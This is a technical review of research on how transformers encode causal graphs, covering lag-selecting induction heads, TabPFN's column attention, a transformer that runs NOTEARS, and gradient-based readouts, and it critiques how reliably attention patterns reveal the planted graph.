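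$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_{i-k})}{\sum_{r} \pi(s_i \mid s_{i-r})},$$

where $r$ runs over the allowed lags.

2. **Layer two gathers the scores.** Its heads bring the values of $\tilde p_{i,k}$ from all earlier positions to the current one.

3. **Layer three selects a lag.** The token about to be predicted, at position $T+1$, has its parent at $T+1-k$. The last position attends there with weight

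$$w_k = \frac{e^{\beta \bar p_k}}{\sum_r e^{\beta \bar p_r}},$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average of $\tilde p_{i,k}$ over the sequence and $\beta$ is a large number. The output matrix then looks up the row of $\pi$ for the copied token.

The researchers call this circuit a selective induction head. An ordinary induction head always uses the same rule to find the token it copies, whereas this one selects a rule based on the sequence.

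### An example with lags 1, 2 and 3

In the three-letter matrix from the start of the report, A is followed by B, B by C, and C by A, each with probability 0.7. One possible sequence with a lag of 2 is B A A C B A C B. The first three letters are roots. The C at position 4 is an unlikely draw, because its parent is the A at position 2 and C follows A with probability 0.2. Each of the last four letters is the most likely successor of its parent.

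The table shows the first layer's attention, with the letter found at each lag in brackets.

| Position | Letter | Lag 1 | Lag 2 (true) | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C | 0.18 (A) | 0.18 (A) | 0.64 (B) |
| 5 | B | 0.13 (C) | 0.44 (A) | 0.44 (A) |
| 6 | A | 0.20 (B) | 0.70 (C) | 0.10 (A) |
| 7 | C | 0.20 (A) | 0.70 (B) | 0.10 (C) |
| 8 | B | 0.20 (C) | 0.70 (A) | 0.10 (B) |
| Average | | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

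Layer two has to bring these fifteen numbers to position 8 without mixing them up. When layer one copies from a position, it also copies that position's code, so the score for lag $k$ at position $i$ ends up in the coordinate for position $i-k$. Position 8's score for lag 2 and position 7's score for lag 1 are both in coordinate 6, and a head that attended to both positions would add them. To prevent this, each head attends only to every third position. One head attends to positions 8 and 5, another to 7 and 4, and a third to 6.

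Layer three then compares the averages. In such a short sequence, the three heads weight the positions slightly unevenly, and the table's values don't account for this. At $\beta = 10$, the last position puts 0.91 of its attention on position 7, 0.06 on position 6 and 0.02 on position 8. At $\beta = 100$, the value the researchers used, nearly all of it goes to position 7. The model copies the C from position 7 and predicts A with probability 0.7.

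### Which layer holds which graph

A readout of the first layer's position block would give three arrows into each of positions 4 to 8. These fifteen arrows are the union of the three possible graphs. They include all five true arrows, so recall is 1, but precision is only 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. The result would be the same for any sequence.

Running the model and taking the largest first-layer weight in each row doesn't solve this. In the example, the largest weight is on the right parent for positions 6, 7 and 8 but on the wrong one for position 4, and there is a tie for the largest weight at position 5. More training wouldn't help, because the first layer processes each position separately, and a single letter is weak evidence about the lag.

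The last row of the third layer does identify the graph of this sequence. It selects lag 2, and applying lag 2 to every position gives all five true arrows and no false ones. Two details could still spoil the readout:

- Row $i$ of the third layer points to the parent of position $i+1$, because the model is predicting the next token. Someone who overlooked this would see position 8 attending to position 7 and conclude that the lag is 1, which would make every arrow wrong.
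- Early rows have seen little of the sequence. Rows 4 and 5 in the example favour lag 3, so a row-by-row readout would give the wrong parents for positions 5 and 6. Using the last row for the whole sequence avoids this, but only because all positions are known to share one lag.

### How close the selection comes to the best possible

The best predictor for this task is Bayesian model averaging. It works out how probable each lag is given the sequence, makes a prediction for each lag, and averages the predictions using those probabilities:

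$$P(s_{T+1} \mid s_{1:T}) = \sum_k P(k \mid s_{1:T})\; \pi(s_{T+1} \mid s_{T+1-k}).$$

If all lags are equally likely beforehand, $P(k \mid s_{1:T})$ is proportional to the product of the transition probabilities along the sequence under lag $k$. In the example, these products are 0.00032 for lag 1, 0.048 for lag 2 and 0.00049 for lag 3. Lag 2 therefore has a probability of 98.3%, and the averaged prediction for A is 0.69. Maximum likelihood uses the lag with the largest product and predicts 0.70. As the sequence gets longer, the two methods converge.

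The hand-built transformer adds normalized scores, whereas these methods multiply probabilities. The difference can matter in short sequences. For example, if a single transition is impossible under lag 3, Bayesian model averaging rules out that lag completely, but the transformer only includes one score of zero in its average.

In a long sequence, the transformer selects the right lag if the true lag has the highest expected score. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that no other lag can have a higher expected score when there are only two lags. Let $P$ be the row of the matrix for the true parent's letter and $Q$ the row for the letter at the other lag. The true lag's expected advantage is then

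$$\sum_x \frac{P(x)\,\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)}{P(x)+Q(x)} = \frac12 \sum_x \frac{\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)^2}{P(x)+Q(x)},$$

which is positive whenever the rows differ. They also prove the result for candidates that are independent of one another. For three or more lags in general, they rely on numerical checks.

### What trained models do

The researchers trained disentangled and standard three-layer transformers on 128-token sequences from a five-letter alphabet, using 256 new sequences at each training step. They tried lags 1 to 3, lags 1 to 5, and the lag sets {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3}, and measured the KL divergence between predicted and true next-token probabilities.

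With enough heads in the second layer, both kinds of trained model performed as well as the hand-built one, which matched maximum likelihood. With lags 1 and 3, trained models came closer to Bayesian model averaging on short sequences. The standard models did well even with 64-dimensional vectors, which are too small for the hand-built solution because it gives each of the 128 positions its own coordinate.

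The trained and hand-built attention maps agree most closely in the first and third layers, where they look almost identical for lags 3, 5 and 7. In the second layer they have similar diagonal patterns but differ in detail, probably because the scores can be gathered without overlap in many ways. The numerical comparison covers only the predictions. Measuring the share of sequences in which the third layer's top weight falls on the correct lag would test the readout more directly.

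The second layer is harder to interpret when it has fewer heads than there are lags. A hand-built model with one head has to ignore most positions, but trained one-head models outperformed it. They evidently combine overlapping scores in a way the researchers could not decode. With five lags and one to three heads, the first and third layers still had their usual patterns, so a readout can work even when the second layer is unexplained.

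Standard two-layer transformers failed to solve the task with lags 1 to 3 in all four combinations of one or three heads per layer. Adding more than three layers made no difference to performance.

### A task that two layers can solve

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* that two layers are enough for a task with far more possible graphs. Each input contains several short sequences, or examples, generated from the same random tree. The parent of each position after the first is drawn uniformly from the earlier positions, so ten positions allow 362,880 trees. The transition matrix is again the same for the whole training set. The model must infer the tree from the complete examples and use it to predict the tokens of a final example.

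The large number of trees is less of a problem than it seems, because the model can infer each position's parent separately. If $x^l_h$ is the token at position $h$ of example $l$, the probability that $h'$ is the parent of $h$ is

$$P(\text{parent of } h = h' \mid \text{examples}) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_l \log \pi(x^l_h \mid x^l_{h'})\big)}{\sum_{h'' < h} \exp\big(\sum_l \log \pi(x^l_h \mid x^l_{h''})\big)}.$$

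This is a softmax, so an attention layer can compute it directly if it has the right scores. In the solution by Wei and colleagues, each first-layer head copies the token at the same position from one example. With ten examples and ten heads, position 4 of the final sequence receives the ten tokens that occurred at position 4 in the examples. The second layer compares these with the ten tokens copied to each earlier position and adds up the log-probabilities.

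Suppose the examples A C B and B A C are the only evidence about position 3, and the three-letter matrix applies. If position 1 is the parent, the transitions are A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.7, so their product is 0.49. If position 2 is the parent, the transitions are C to B and A to C, each with probability 0.2, so their product is 0.04. The second layer's attention is then 0.92 on position 1 and 0.08 on position 2.

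In this solution, an intermediate weight therefore reflects uncertainty about which position is the single parent. If two positions had weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a readout that included every position above a cutoff of 0.3 would wrongly report two parents. Wei and colleagues prove that the weight on the true parent tends to 1 as the number of examples grows, provided that no transition or token is too rare and that each parent carries some information about its child.

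Their trained models approach this solution but do not fully reach it. In one experiment with ten examples, ten positions, five letters and ten first-layer heads, they measured the average $-\log$ attention weight on the true parent. The trained model scored 0.95 after 1,024 steps, and exact Bayesian model averaging scored 0.35. These values correspond to typical weights of a little under 0.4 and about 0.7. Three of the ten heads had not specialized in copying from one example, which probably explains part of the gap.

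This experiment used a simplified architecture with relative positions, where a head's score depends on how far apart two tokens are within and between examples. Standard two-layer transformers with feed-forward layers and five or ten first-layer heads also learned to attend to the true parents, and their loss gradually approached that of Bayesian model averaging. The trees in these tests had only five positions.

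The weights also show what stays fixed across inputs. The second layer's comparison block should hold the logarithm of the transition matrix. Adding a constant to one column of that block changes the scores of all candidate parents equally, so the softmax removes it. After adjusting for these column constants, the learned block matched the true matrix with an error of 0.03 in one experiment. Normalizing over rows instead gave an error of 0.35, which would have wrongly suggested that the model had learned something else. The match was looser, with an error of 0.14, in a shorter run that also trained the output weights.

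### Why the two results are compatible

In Wei and colleagues' task, the examples are aligned, so all the evidence about whether position 2 is the parent of position 4 is at positions 2 and 4 of each example. Each head can therefore collect its share with one fixed rule. In the lag task, the evidence is spread along a single sequence. The three-layer solution first compares tokens at each lag, then gathers the results and selects a lag.

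Wei and colleagues say that a small modification of their solution also handles the lag task in two layers. One way is to use a separate first-layer head for every distance, so that the last position receives a copy of the whole sequence and each candidate parent receives a copy shifted by the corresponding lag. The second layer can then compare the two copies token by token and add up the log-probabilities. For sequences of 128 tokens and lags up to 3, this requires about 125 heads in the first layer.

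The two-layer models that failed had at most three heads, so this method could use only a few transitions from each sequence. Their failure therefore doesn't show that two layers are too few in principle. A three-layer model needs fewer heads because it can compare tokens before it gathers the evidence. It is an open question whether gradient descent would find the two-layer solution with 125 heads.

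Two-layer attention also has a limitation when the tokens are vectors of real numbers. Wei and colleagues studied the case where each vector is a rotated and slightly shrunken copy of its parent plus Gaussian noise. The exact Bayesian score for a candidate parent includes the candidate's squared length. Their restricted model cannot produce this term because its scores contain only products of the candidate's vectors with the child's. Trained models still chose the right parents with around 20 examples, but did noticeably worse than the Bayesian calculation with only a few.

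### TabPFN: a new graph for every table

In tabular prediction, the model receives a whole dataset as input, and each dataset may have its own graph. TabPFN v2 is pretrained to take a table of examples and predict one column, the target, for new rows without changing its weights. The relevant attention is between columns.

For *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, the researchers generated 300 random causal models with linear relations and 300 with nonlinear ones. Each had 5 to 12 variables and supplied 150 training rows and 50 test rows. They then checked whether the target's attention ranked its parents above the other variables. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen parent gets more attention than a randomly chosen non-parent, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the linear models, averaged over the six heads, with layers numbered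 from 0:

| Layer | Target is a category | Target is a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 2–3 | 0.44–0.45 | 0.47–0.60 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The jump at layer 4 is clear for numerical targets, but for categorical targets most of the improvement comes at layer 5. The value of 0.19 at layer 1 is far below chance, so parents usually get less attention than other variables there. A readout from that layer would mostly pick out the wrong variables, although reversing its ranking would give 0.81.

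By layer 11, the average parent receives 0.28 of the target's attention. Indirect causes and unrelated variables each receive about 0.08. Parents that raise the target and parents that lower it receive almost the same amount, so the attention doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative.

These scores are high, but the test is easier than recovering a whole graph. AUROC evaluates a ranking and doesn't require a cutoff between parents and non-parents. The target was also the last variable in the causal order every time, so it had no effects in the table. The parents of such a target are exactly the variables a model needs to predict it well, so the test cannot separate attention to causes from attention to variables that are useful for prediction.

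Edges between the other variables are much harder to find. Individual heads have an average AUROC of 0.51 or 0.52, barely above chance, and the best single head reaches 0.65. The logistic regression on all six heads scores between 0.60 and 0.68 in every layer. Attention therefore contains only a little information about these edges, spread over several heads.

*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) instead trained a decoder to predict causal graphs from TabPFN's internal vectors, leaving the model unchanged. The decoder worked best with vectors from layers 4 to 6, close to where the attention signal appears. Its average precision fell as the number of variables and possible edges increased.

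The best layer may depend on the task, so a layer chosen on one kind of data may not suit another. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) switched off individual heads in a later version, TabPFN-2.5, on two synthetic datasets. The head with the largest effect was in layer 0 on one dataset and layer 16 on the other, though two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

### Changing TabPFN's attention

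*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* also intervenes on the attention by adding a constant to the target's attention scores for selected variables, such as its ancestors in a causal graph, without changing the trained weights. This should change the prediction if it depends on which variables the target attends to.

The main test used 144 synthetic causal models in which some mechanisms changed between the training and test rows. AUROC here measures how well the model predicts the target, not how well its attention finds edges. Directing attention toward the causal variables raised AUROC by 0.011 when the researchers chose the constant without using test data, and by 0.029 when they tuned it on data with the same kind of change. Random graphs produced no gain, and the gain grew as the researchers used more of the true graph.

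The effect was larger in a dataset of 11 proteins whose causal graph is known. The target was a protein called P38, with one of its direct causes left out of the table, and the test data came from an experiment that altered the system. Boosting attention to P38's one remaining ancestor raised AUROC by 0.092, from 0.459 to 0.551, compared with a gain of 0.013 for a random graph. The 0.092 gain is an upper bound, because the researchers used the test data to choose how much to boost attention. For another protein, the best result came from reducing attention to its ancestors, which the experiment had also disturbed.

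Other interventions had no clear benefit. Predictions for three outcomes in hospital data changed by at most 0.006, which is within the range of noise. When every variable in the table was already an ancestor of the target, boosting them all left their relative weights unchanged, so the intervention could not help. Changing attention at a fixed strength between the non-target variables was useless or harmful.

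The interventions show that the target's attention affects TabPFN's predictions and that a correct graph is a better guide for changing that attention than a random one. They are weaker evidence that the model had inferred the graph on its own, because the researchers supplied it.

A fixed intervention that ignores the individual dataset may not work. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* tried to steer TabPFN's predictions by adding the same vector to its activations, but the effect did not carry over to new samples. The paper attributes this to TabPFN representing relationships through context-dependent attention rather than a fixed direction. One would expect this if the weights hold a procedure and the graph exists only while the model processes a table.

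### A transformer that runs a causal discovery algorithm

The procedure in the weights could even be a complete causal discovery algorithm. Roy and Karmakar (2026), in *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, worked out weights that make a transformer run a close relative of NOTEARS, the continuous optimization method in the earlier 10-position comparison. The algorithm keeps a table $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the candidate edge from variable $i$ to variable $j$. It repeatedly adjusts the table to fit the data, pushes small entries to zero and penalizes cycles.

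The penalty uses the quantity

$$h(W) = \mathrm{tr}\Big[\Big(I + \frac{W \odot W}{N}\Big)^{N}\Big] - p,$$

where $p$ is the number of variables, $N$ is a power of two at least as large as $p$, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and tr sums the diagonal. It is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. The transformer computes the high power by repeated squaring, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. One update takes 16 layers for up to 16 variables and 22 for up to 100. A hundred updates at the smaller size would take 1,600 layers.

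The model also has to carry a multiplier from one update to the next. This number sets how strongly the algorithm penalizes cycles. It depends on earlier updates, so the model cannot work it out from the current graph. Two runs with the same $W$ but different multipliers can produce different graphs at the next step. Once the graph has no cycles, the update does not correct errors in the multiplier, so small errors can add up.

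This transformer stores the current graph in the vectors that pass between layers, with one row of $W$ for each variable. The graph also appears briefly in the attention during the first squaring step, when one head's scores are exactly the squared edge weights divided by $N$. Each squaring adds longer paths to the scores, so a later layer can show a strong connection between two variables with no direct edge. The scores run from cause to effect, the opposite direction to attention in the planted-graph models.

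Roy and Karmakar confirmed that their model reproduces the algorithm's updates to within floating-point precision. On synthetic data and seven published benchmark networks, replaying the updates gave the same graphs as the original algorithm, including its mistakes.

They set these weights by hand in a model with linear attention, which has no softmax. When they trained ordinary attention models on the same updates, the models did not reliably reproduce the updates or transfer to larger graphs. Longer training or a different architecture might change this, but it is still unknown whether gradient descent can find such weights even in the architecture they designed. The lag and shared-tree tasks are much easier to learn because the model only has to score a limited set of candidates with a known transition matrix, and trained models learned to do so.

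## Does the readout survive in deeper transformers?

A first-layer readout works because each vector entering that layer describes a single position. When position 3 attends to position 2 in this layer, it can receive only the token at position 2 and its position code. After one layer of attention, the vector at position 2 also contains information about tokens at other positions, and a later layer that attends to position 2 may be using any of that information.

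### A dependence that no attention pattern shows

Consider a two-layer disentangled transformer whose input is three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and whose output comes from position 3.

1. In layer one, position 2 puts all its attention on position 1, while positions 1 and 3 attend to themselves. Position 2 now holds both $x_2$ and a copy of $x_1$.
2. In layer two, position 3 puts all its attention on position 2 and receives both numbers.
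3. The output matrix combines them into $u\,x_1 + v\,x_2$, where $u$ and $v$ are learned weights.

If $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, the output is $x_1$, even though position 3 never attends to position 1 in either layer. If $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, the output is $x_2$, but both attention patterns are unchanged. No rule that uses only the attention patterns can therefore distinguish these two models.

Attention rollout is meant to correct for mixing by following such paths. In its simplest form, it multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers. Here it assigns all of position 3's weight to position 1, which is right for the first model but wrong for the second. The derivatives of the output with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $u$ and $v$, so they identify the right input in both models.

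Mixing also makes it harder to keep an edge out of a model. Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025), in *Transforming Causality*, built a multi-layer forecaster that lets users rule out causes, for example by declaring that variable 1 does not affect variable 3. Even if every layer blocks attention from variable 3 to variable 1, variable 2 can pick up information about variable 1 in the first layer and pass it to variable 3 in the second. To prevent this, they give each variable separate source and target tokens. Targets can attend to sources, but the sources of different variables cannot attend to one another, so each source token describes only one variable, however many layers the model has. This separation, which ordinary transformers lack, would also make attention easier to read, although the researchers extract their graph from gradients.

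### The gradient readout

Wang and colleagues also read the graph from gradients, and they prove conditions under which this should work. Their data are time series of several variables. Each variable's value depends on selected values from earlier time steps, plus noise and possibly unobserved influences. The transformer receives a window of past values, with one token for each variable at each step, and forecasts the next step.

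Let $Y$ be the value to forecast and $X_1, \dots, X_d$ all the past values in the window. For each candidate parent $X_j$, define

$$H_j = \mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \log p(Y \mid X_1, \dots, X_d)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This measures how strongly the distribution of $Y$ responds to a small change in $X_j$ when all the other past values stay the same. The theorem states that $X_j$ is a parent of $Y$ exactly when $H_j > 0$, under four assumptions:

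- Given the parents, the unobserved influences on $Y$ are independent of the other candidates (conditional exogeneity).
- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The window is long enough to include every parent.
- Variables are independent only where the graph implies it, and never because two effects happen to cancel (faithfulness).

The proof uses the fact that $H_j = 0$ means $Y$ and $X_j$ are independent given all the other candidates. The first assumption guarantees this independence when $X_j$ is not a parent of $Y$, and faithfulness rules it out when $X_j$ is a parent. Holding the other candidates fixed excludes grandparents and siblings, which can be informative on their own but add nothing once the parents are known.

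If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance $\sigma^2$, $H_j$ simplifies to the average squared derivative of the best forecast, divided by $\sigma^2$. For example, if the best forecast is $0.8\,a_{t-1} + 0.3\,b_{t-2}$ and $\sigma = 1$, the two parents have $H$ values of 0.64 and 0.09, and every other candidate has 0.

The theorem also requires inputs that vary continuously, so it does not directly cover sequences of letters. The random-matrix task of Nichani and colleagues also violates the first assumption, because the transition matrix is an unobserved influence on the next token. Earlier tokens carry information about the matrix, so a good prediction depends on many tokens that are not parents. The gradient readout therefore suits data in which the rules stay the same and the model can store them.

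The theorem is about the true distribution, not attention or transformers, so it applies to any model that has learned this distribution well enough, whatever its depth. Wang and colleagues found that a convolutional network did about as well as a deep transformer in many settings. On a benchmark with air-quality, traffic and medical data, a two-layer feed-forward network beat a one-layer transformer on two of the three datasets. A successful gradient readout thus shows which inputs the output depends on, but not where in the model the graph is, or whether it has a definite location at all.

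In practice, the readout approximates $H_j$ in three steps:

1. For each forecast, multiply every input by the gradient of the forecast with respect to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method with modified gradient rules for attention and normalization, makes these values less noisy.
2. Average their absolute values over many windows.
3. For each variable, report the $k$ candidates with the highest averages as parents.

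Wang and colleagues trained their models to minimize squared error, so the forecasts are means. A parent that changed only the variance of $Y$ would have a positive $H_j$, but this readout would miss it. Wang and colleagues also shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured how much the forecast changed. The changes correlated strongly with the averages from step 2, which supports using gradients as a measure of what the model responds to.

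### What the F1 scores measure

The basic test had 10 variables with an average of about three parents each, lags of up to 5 steps, linear effects, Gaussian noise and no hidden variables. The table shows how the readout did when the researchers changed one or two of these settings. The last column gives the highest F1 possible for a readout that must report exactly three parents for every variable.

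| Data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 25 variables | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 50 variables | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 100 variables | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 25 variables, nonlinear | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 50 variables, nonlinear | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 100 variables, nonlinear | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
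| Lags up to 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Lags up to 25 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lags up to 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Uniform, mixed or unequal-variance noise | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 hidden variables | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 hidden variables | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 hidden variables | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The reported scores fit $k = 3$ exactly. With $k = 3$ and 10 variables, the readout always reports 30 edges. The graphs in the basic test had 27.3 edges on average, so even a perfect ranking would produce an average of 2.7 false edges and an F1 of about 0.95. The model reached this maximum with every type of noise. That is a good result, but the test could have shown an effect of noise only if noise had made the readout miss true edges.

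The ceiling also explains the scores with hidden variables. As more variables were hidden, the average number of edges among the visible ones fell to 22.7, then 20, then 13.3, but the readout always returned 30. It found every true edge each time, so the whole drop from 0.95 to 0.60 came from setting $k$ too high. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to spurious links that the transformer learned. Hidden common causes can produce such links, since they can violate the first assumption, but a model that had learned none would have got the same scores. DYNOTEARS, an optimization method for time series that doesn't fix the number of edges in advance, scored 0.93 with 10 hidden variables.

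Choosing $k = 3$ also uses knowledge of the planted graph. In a sensitivity test on linear data, F1 changed considerably when $k$ was far from the true average. The researchers also tried keeping the strongest edges in the whole graph instead of a fixed number per variable. This works better when some variables have many parents and others few, but it requires estimating the total number of edges.

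The nonlinear scores are far enough below the ceiling to show real failures. With 10 variables, average F1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the type of function, and generally improved with more data. The theorem's guarantee holds only for a model that has learned the distribution. Relevance was also skewed towards the most recent time step, even when earlier steps contained true parents. Still, the transformer did better than the alternatives on the larger nonlinear graphs. With 25 variables, the next best method scored 0.39.

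Nonlinear data with long lags appear to be an exception, with an F1 of 0.95 or 0.96. However, several comparison methods have identical scores and standard deviations on the linear and nonlinear versions of this test. This suggests that some of the nonlinear results come from the linear data.

When the graph itself changed partway through the series, recovery depended heavily on the number of graphs. With two linear graphs, F1 rose from 0.62 on 50,000 samples to 0.79 on a million. With ten, it rose only from 0.20 to 0.25.

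### One layer against four

Wang and colleagues also compared the gradient readout with raw attention scores in models with one layer and with four. Attention gave a much more accurate graph in the one-layer models and agreed better with the gradients there, while little of the graph could be read from attention in the four-layer models. But when the data were nonlinear or had long lags, the gradient readout recovered the graph more accurately from the deeper models, so they had learned more of it than the one-layer models had.

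This is the clearest evidence that depth harms the attention readout, but it doesn't show that attention in a deep model is always uninformative. A model with four layers of four heads has 16 attention patterns, and one of them could match the graph even if the patterns taken together do not. For instance, the three-layer model that selects a lag shows the right lag in its last layer.

The gradient readout has its own difficulties with large pretrained models. The researchers applied it to Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, using linear data the model had not been trained on. The model's forecasts were good, but the graphs read from it were not very accurate. Both improved after some training on the new data. The graphs improved even without further training when the researchers added random vectors to mark which variable each token belonged to.

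In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often disagreed with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that whether attention explains a prediction depends on how explanation is defined. They also objected that altering the weights separately for each input after training is a poor test of a model that learned its attention together with its other parameters. Wen and colleagues accept that these criticisms do not completely invalidate attention-based methods, but consider them a reason for more rigorous tests, which planted data make possible.

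### Several circuits for one graph

Besides mixing, another problem is that the training loss depends only on a model's outputs, so circuits with the same outputs have the same loss even if their attention patterns differ. For example, suppose each token depends on the three before it and the transition table changes with every sequence. The model has to collect those three tokens at each position, find earlier places where the same three occurred in the same order, and average what came next, and at least four known circuits do this.

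The most readable circuit has a separate first-layer head for each parent. Nichani and colleagues found this circuit in their trained models with three heads.

A single head can also collect all three tokens, but their weights must differ. Equal weights would lose the order, since A, B and A have the same average as A, A and B. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, solve this with weights that double at each step back. *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses weights that triple, which gives 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13 for the tokens one, two and three steps back. For A, B and A, in that order, the head outputs 10/13 A and 3/13 B. For A, A and B, it outputs 4/13 A and 9/13 B. Every ordered combination produces a different mixture, so the next attention layer can look for identical mixtures.

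The last position has to match the parents of the next token, so it needs a mixture that includes its own token. Rajaraman and colleagues add a third attention layer for this. *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses only two layers, with the feed-forward network between them adjusting the mixture. The farthest token always has more than two thirds of the weight, so the network can identify it with a threshold, subtract it and add the current token.

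The fourth circuit, also from Rajaraman and colleagues, has one head per layer and no feed-forward networks. In layer one, each position copies the token one step back, so it then holds two tokens. In layer two, it copies the vector two steps back, which also holds two, so it ends up with four. The number of tokens doubles with each layer, and a final layer does the matching. (The paper's stated total of $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers for $k$ parents seems to leave out this final layer, since it would allow one layer for a single parent, while the paper's own construction for that case has two.)

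The table compares the four circuits. Its last column gives the F1 of a readout that takes the top-weighted earlier position from every head before the matching layer.

| Circuit | Attention layers | Steps back that attention shows | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per parent | 2 | 1, 2 and 3, in separate heads | 1.00 |
| One head, rising weights, feed-forward network | 2 | 1, 2 and 3, with weights 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69 | 0.50 |
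| One head per layer, rising weights | 3 | 0 to 2 in layer one, 1 to 3 in layer two | 0.80 |
| One head per layer, doubling | 3 | 1 in layer one, 2 in layer two | 0.80 |

A low cutoff would fix the readout for the second circuit, but only if there are few parents. With eight parents and weights that triple from one parent to the next, the nearest parent gets a weight of only 0.0003.

No cutoff recovers the parent three steps back in the doubling circuit, because it does not appear in any attention pattern. The model reaches it by going one step and then two. With seven parents, the layers before the match attend one, two and four steps back, so the other four parents are missing and F1 falls to 0.6. If the final layer ignores the extra tokens, the same three patterns also work for four, five or six parents, and the attention patterns before the match then cannot show how many parents there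 are.

### Which circuit does training find?

Rajaraman and colleagues found that single-head models can do better than predicting from one previous token. Edelman and colleagues had reported that they could not, but had trained them for less time. Rajaraman's two-layer models learned sequences with up to four parents per token, and the three-layer models reached a low loss with eight, the largest number tried.

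Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a two-layer model without feed-forward networks or layer normalization needs more than $k - 3$ heads in its first layer to match on $k$ parents, if attention in that layer depends only on positions. With four parents, a single head is therefore too few, so the trained two-layer models must have relied on feed-forward networks, layer normalization, or attention that varies with the tokens. With one parent, first-layer attention barely varied between sequences and almost always fell on the previous token, but it depended somewhat more on the tokens when there were more parents.

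*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence of a specific circuit. It shows the attention of a trained two-layer, single-head model on sequences with three parents per token. First-layer attention rises from one step back to three steps back and is zero beyond that, as in the construction with tripling weights. Second-layer attention closely resembles the ideal matching pattern. A readout that kept only the top weight would therefore find one of the three parents in this model, but all three in the three-head models of Nichani and colleagues, even though the planted graph is the same.

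### Brackets: different attention in every run

Attention can differ between training runs even when the architecture is fixed. Wen and colleagues measured this on their bracket task, in which the model must predict the closing bracket that matches the last one still open. They trained each architecture from 40 random starting points and compared the second-layer attention patterns on one string of 16 brackets, using the sum of squared differences between two patterns. The difference between runs averaged 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 between random patterns, so the patterns of two trained models differed almost as much as two random patterns.

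Their theory explains how such different patterns can work. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it no longer matters for the prediction, so a model can give the opening and closing brackets contributions that cancel. In "( [ ]", the square brackets cancel and leave only the round one, which shows that ")" is the right closing bracket. This works even with uniform attention, because a feed-forward network can find the last open bracket among the remaining contributions. Models with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy. For models whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, the researchers prove that, under mild conditions, optimal prediction at every length requires this kind of cancellation.

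A related theorem applies to readouts that use a single block of weights. Wen and colleagues show that deleting weights from a large random transformer can make it approximate any given smaller one. For any one matrix in the large model, two different sets of deletions can leave that matrix with the same entries but make the whole model imitate different transformers, so that matrix alone cannot show what the model computes. The argument shows only that such pairs of models exist, and training may never produce one.

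The bracket results don't carry over directly to a fixed planted graph. The matching bracket is in a different place in every string, so a position block could not store it. The trained models also generalized poorly to strings about 16 times longer than those in training, which suggests that many had not found a fully correct method. Most importantly, the average difference between runs fell from over 2 to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer's output to one simple code for type and depth, so the variation depended on how constrained the model was. The disentangled models of Nichani and colleagues may be readable partly because their architecture also leaves fewer ways to solve the task.

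### Trees: when depth helps

In some data, the mixing of tokens makes deeper layers readable. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, generated sequences from a tree with four levels below its root. The root symbol produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on until there are 16. The model receives only these 16, so the parent in every link of the planted graph is hidden from it.

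The best predictor for such data is belief propagation, an exact algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree. It combines neighbouring symbols to infer the hidden symbol above them, and repeats this level by level up to the root. A transformer that works this way needs vectors in its later layers that describe whole groups of positions.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with bidirectional attention to fill in masked symbols or identify the root. The attention maps, averaged over 10,000 sequences, followed the hierarchy layer by layer, in an order consistent with belief propagation. The models' predicted probabilities were also close to the exact ones, even on sequences drawn uniformly at random instead of from the tree.

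They then varied the planted structure, which is a stronger test than seeing that two pictures look alike. Their data generator can remove the upper levels of the tree, so that distant blocks of symbols are related only through the root. Models trained on such data to identify the root behaved like belief propagation with the same levels missing, even when tested on the full tree. They also compared the attention maps of models trained on different versions and tested what information each layer contained, and found that successive layers reconstructed relationships over increasingly long distances.

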